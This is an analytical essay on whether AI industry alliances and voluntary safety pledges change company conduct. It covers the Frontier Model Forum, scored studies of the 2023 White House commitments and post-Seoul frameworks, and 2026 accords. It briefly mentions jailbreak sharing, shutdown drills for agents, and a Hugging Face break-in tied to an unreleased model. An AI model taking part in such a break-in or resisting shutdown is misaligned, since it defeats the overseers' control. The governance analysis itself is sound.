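GoodAI expected early alliances to be "superficial PR coalitions", and there is a decent case that it was right. The Partnership on AI can point to few changes in conduct. The Frontier Model Forum took twenty months to produce a sharing agreement and almost another year to publish a report on it, which contained no numbers. Some of the most important steps towards cooperation and restraint happened outside the Forum, including the 2025 cross-evaluation, the embedded evaluators, and the decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic to delay training. When Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted common standards for testing models, they started planning a new organisation, although all three already belonged to the Forum, whose mandate includes standards. They may have wanted a body with a wider job or fewer members to persuade, but starting a new one is still an odd choice if the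 Forum could already restrain any of its members.

The Forum's choice of subjects also deserves some suspicion. In February 2026 it published a brief on harmful distillation the same day Anthropic published an article about detecting it. Meserole later told Congress that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail unless something was done about distillation. He may be right, but distillation also lets competitors copy the members' products. The members' cooperation against it is therefore weak evidence that they would cooperate on something that cost them money.

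The sharing agreement is the strongest evidence that the alliance is more than publicity. A private channel attracts little publicity because outsiders can't see what is shared. Members had to have their lawyers negotiate rules about trade secrets and competition law, then give rivals descriptions of weaknesses in AI safeguards. A company that only wanted a good headline could have stopped after the 2023 announcement. The jailbreak scale is further evidence, because such dull, detailed work has little publicity value.

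So it goes too far to call the Forum's technical work mere publicity. That criticism fits much better when a member cites the Forum as evidence of its own restraint. The Forum probably passes the fifth test for small things, such as learning about a jailbreak sooner, but there is no sign that it passes for large ones, such as delaying a release. An independent reviewer could settle whether it passes for small things in a few weeks by picking ten shared reports and asking each recipient what it did next.

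### Why useful work doesn't restrain anyone

An alliance can be good at technical work and bad at restraint because restraint costs its members far more. If a company spends $50,000 finding a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models, telling them costs almost nothing, and it can expect useful warnings in return. It would share the finding even with partners it didn't much trust. Delaying a release by six weeks could cost the same company hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost is highest when it is ahead. The company therefore has a strong incentive to support joint technical work and keep release delays off the agenda.

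The way alliances make decisions adds to the problem. Suppose six members discuss how long to wait before releasing a model that has failed a safety test, and the longest delays they would accept are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 weeks. If all six have to agree, there will be no delay. If four votes are enough, they can agree on four weeks. But the two members who wanted less can then resign and sell their models while the others wait, and the remaining four may soon regret their vote.

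The members also pay for the alliance and supply its information. Even honest staff may avoid a subject that would make two members leave, because the sharing channel would then lose a third of its sources. Over time the staff will tend to choose projects that every member likes.

Good technical work can speed up development. With a reliable scale for jailbreak severity, a developer can fix the three worst flaws, leave thirty minor ones, and release its model a month earlier. Customers may be just as safe as they would have been with the later release, but someone who hoped the alliance would give safety researchers more time would be disappointed.

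A developer outside the Forum should still accept a place in the sharing agreement if the Forum offers one. It would risk very little, and one early warning could be worth the legal fees. But it shouldn't treat a rival's membership as evidence that the rival would also keep a promise to pause.

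## Judging signed pledges by company conduct

An alliance can exist for years without requiring much of its members. A signed pledge at least puts promises in writing, so anyone can compare them with what the signatories did.

An auditor should first split the pledge into duties specific enough to check with a yes-or-no question. "Keep model weights secure" is too broad, but "let only staff who need the weights use them" is specific enough. The auditor should decide what evidence would show whether the company has kept each duty before looking for it, because almost anything can look like progress afterwards. The auditor then marks each duty as kept, broken, unproven or not yet due.

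The "unproven" verdict matters because companies publish little about most of their promises. Suppose a pledge has ten duties, and a company has kept four, broken one and published nothing about the other five. It has kept between 40% and 90% of the pledge. Reporting 40% would treat a secretive company as a dishonest one. Silence counts as a breach only if the company had promised to publish something.

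### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done.

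Researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording. A company got a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the wording required. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, so the commitments left a lot open to interpretation.

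The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images and audio | 92% | Companies whose models make neither generally got full marks automatically |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, which is also good advertising |
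| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with a government |
| Red-team models (attack them to find flaws) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every kind of risk on the list |
| Use AI on society's greatest problems | 35% | No company showed that it was helping citizens understand AI |
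| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The automatic points for labelling flatter companies that only make text models. Without them, Cohere's overall score falls from 43% to 35%.

The two averages for weight security come from an inconsistency over Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. Wang and colleagues list it in their text among 11 companies that scored zero, but give it full marks in their table. Full marks for Palantir raise the average from 17% to 23%, but weight security is the weakest area either way. Some secrecy about defences is sensible, but at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

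Information sharing had four indicators. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Nine got the point for sharing information with other companies, and seven got the point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with a government, because both had agreements giving the institute access to their models.

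Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% across all 30 indicators, while the other companies averaged 41%. This gap is weak evidence that the Forum improves its members' conduct. Joining the Forum was nearly enough to satisfy two of the indicators, which could explain about 7 percentage points of the gap. The members are also mostly very large companies, with plenty of staff to write public reports.

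### Google's score for sharing information

Google scored three out of four on information sharing. The last column below applies the stricter verdicts to the same evidence.

| Duty | Evidence that Wang and colleagues found | Their score | Stricter verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information with other companies | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum | 1 | Unproven |
| Share information with governments | Conferences and meetings, but no lasting arrangement | 0 | Unproven |
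| Join a forum on safety standards | Membership of the Forum and the government consortium | 1 | Kept |
| Use a forum that shares information on risks | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum | 1 | Unproven |

Google earned two of its three points solely for being a member of the Forum, whose members didn't sign their agreement to share threat information until March 2025, after the study's cut-off. Membership showed that Google had other companies to share information with, but not that it had shared any. Under the stricter method, one of Google's duties counts as kept, three as unproven and none as broken, so its score could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

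A breach would have been hard to prove anyway, because the companies had promised only to "work toward information sharing", and a company could arguably do that by holding one meeting about it.

Google's record on public reporting is easier to criticise. The commitments called for public reports that included the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Google described three kinds of external testing of its Gemini model but left out the results, which comes close to a breach.

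### What public evidence can miss

Wang and colleagues left out press reports, leaks and outside research, so each company largely controlled its own score. That is fair to the companies, but a company caught breaking a pledge loses no points for it. A developer could carelessly let a thief steal its model weights and still keep its points for security.

Companies also gain points for good conduct under this method without losing any for bad conduct. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection charities, even though they noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

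Companies' accounts of their own compliance need checking too. Meta claimed it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing documents about its models. Wang and colleagues rejected that claim because they counted only information that wasn't already public.

Which models a pledge covers can matter as much as what it requires. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could have released one slightly weaker than GPT-4 without any obligation under the pledge. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

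### The frameworks that followed Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks, and others joined later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

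The 65 weighted criteria, borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. A firm promise scores higher than "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was demanding, but a company that copied the best rule on each subject from its competitors would have scored 54%.

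Six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no framework, which broke their promise to publish one.

Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90% on sharing information with peers and governments. Amazon scored 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so a second opinion on G42's score would be useful.

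OpenAI's 10% reflects what Stelling and colleagues found its framework committed it to, while the 100% it got for information sharing in the White House study reflects what it had done. OpenAI had given a government institute access to its models but had promised very little about what it would share in future. A potential partner should want to know both what a company has shared and what it has committed to share.

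A written promise doesn't guarantee good conduct either. In July 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although the company had committed to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4's hacking ability also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds and replaced "would" with "may" in several places.

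In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, outside experts grade companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The index has rated Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because Meta's framework made more explicit promises. A company choosing a partner should give more weight to the index on this point, because a rival's conduct matters more than how well it writes its promises.

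Compliance audits can be narrow, too. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. The certification of chemical companies had the same weakness.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so the frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them so loose that they can't be broken.

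### The White House Accord

The accord that President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026 fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it sets out what companies "should" do. This wording is softer than the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* suggests. That article, which quotes most of the text, describes the accord as one that "mandates" four layers of controls. The firmest line comes at the end, where the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

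The Accord is not a law and sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding" but also described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the FTC, which can sue companies for deceiving customers, could act against a company that breaks its public commitment. It would be much easier for the FTC to prove that a company falsely claimed to have hired an auditor than that it failed to keep its controls "robust".

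At first the Accord had no deadlines. The companies and the White House set some on 3 December, as CNA reported.

| Duty in the Accord | Date set on 3 December | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Published standards, including a result that would count as failing |
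| Have an internal team check that the controls work | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | The name of its head, and whom that person reports to |
| Have an independent outsider assess the controls | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, and who can end the contract |
| Have an independent board committee oversee the work | "Aim" to review compliance by 31 January 2027 | The date of the meeting and the members' names |
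| Fix any problems found | None | A list of flaws, with dates for retesting them |
| Meet regularly to update standards | None | The dates of the meetings and what changed |

In early December, the first four duties should be judged "not yet due". The last two have no deadline, so companies can put them off indefinitely without technically breaking their pledge.

The deadlines also require less than the duties do. The Accord calls for an outside assessment of each company's controls, but by 31 December a company only has to hire an auditor. If it waits until then, the audit probably won't be finished when the directors meet in January. They could still ask the auditor what access it has and whether the company has refused any of its requests.

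SaferAI's scores suggest that parts of the Accord could be new for several of its six signatories, although AI Central, a newsletter, argues that all of them already had its controls. Only OpenAI's framework gave a board committee clear oversight of AI risks. Anthropic scored 25% on that criterion, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI scored 10% or less. None of the six scored above 25% for internal audit. These companies may have had committees and auditors that their frameworks didn't mention, and some may have added them since.

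The best evidence of change will therefore come from the companies that had to change most. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside assessors, so they can meet the December deadline by naming one. If Nvidia or SpaceXAI gave an outsider real access for the first time, that would be stronger evidence.

AI Central makes a stronger point about the Accord's suggestion that governments might eventually turn its steps into law. If they did, the six signatories would have written the rules for smaller competitors too, which is the danger Cohere's Aidan Gomez sees in industry standards.

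### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 a different group signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published a day earlier, lists six countries and ten companies. The extra company is Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, and neither government explains why it is on only one list. The declaration was still open to new signatures, and its text also changed slightly, with the Dutch version adding "verification" to a list of areas that need urgent results. Anyone planning to audit a pledge should save a dated copy on the day of signing.

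The Canadian news site BetaKit noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Nvidia and SpaceXAI are on neither list, so OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris call.

Much of the declaration would be hard to break. Developers commit to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could satisfy that by carrying on as before. The signatories also recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, which doesn't commit them to having one.

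Two duties are more useful for judging conduct. Developers promise to build a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover unreleased models like the main one behind the Hugging Face break-in. An outsider could test the promise in a drill by timing how long it takes to stop every agent after the order is given. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a public repository. Anyone can check whether the repository exists, but the declaration sets no date for it.

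A signatory's record on earlier pledges is also useful evidence. Mistral had promised a safety framework after Seoul, and SaferAI found that it hadn't published one. Mistral's partners in the Paris call could reasonably ask for that framework before relying on its new promises.

### Did the pledges change anything?

The White House study can't show whether the 2023 commitments changed companies' conduct, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories did better than the next eight (69% against 45%) because the commitments already suited how those seven worked. They suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did about each promise and what they would have done anyway.

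There is better evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, and nine more companies did afterwards. Some of the nine might have written one anyway, but promising to publish by a particular date probably helped. However, seven of the nine scored below 20% in SaferAI's assessment, so the pledge did more to get frameworks published than to secure strong commitments in them.

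Anthropic made the boldest promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it committed to pausing if it couldn't make a dangerous model acceptably safe. The policy affected its conduct in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. But Anthropic has never publicly reported halting a model's training because of the promise.

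In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while its rivals carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It had also hoped that governments would adopt similar rules, but few had. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

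Anthropic's argument is reasonable, and any company considering a pause alone has the same problem. But competition was always the most likely reason for wanting to break the promise, so Anthropic withdrew it when outsiders most needed it. Anthropic announced the change openly, so it wasn't a breach. Stelling and colleagues contrast its long public explanation with xAI and Google DeepMind, which weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification.

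Later that year Anthropic postponed its next main training run, although it no longer had an unconditional promise to pause. The delay suggests that promises are an unreliable guide to a company's restraint, which may be more or less than it promised. One delay doesn't prove much, though, especially as METR found Anthropic's development speeding up.

A partner should therefore ask how easily a company can change its promise. A better pledge would require 90 days' notice before the company could weaken it, and would keep the old rule for models already in training. With that clause, Anthropic's promise to pause would have lasted until late May 2026, and the company's critics would have had three months to argue for keeping it.
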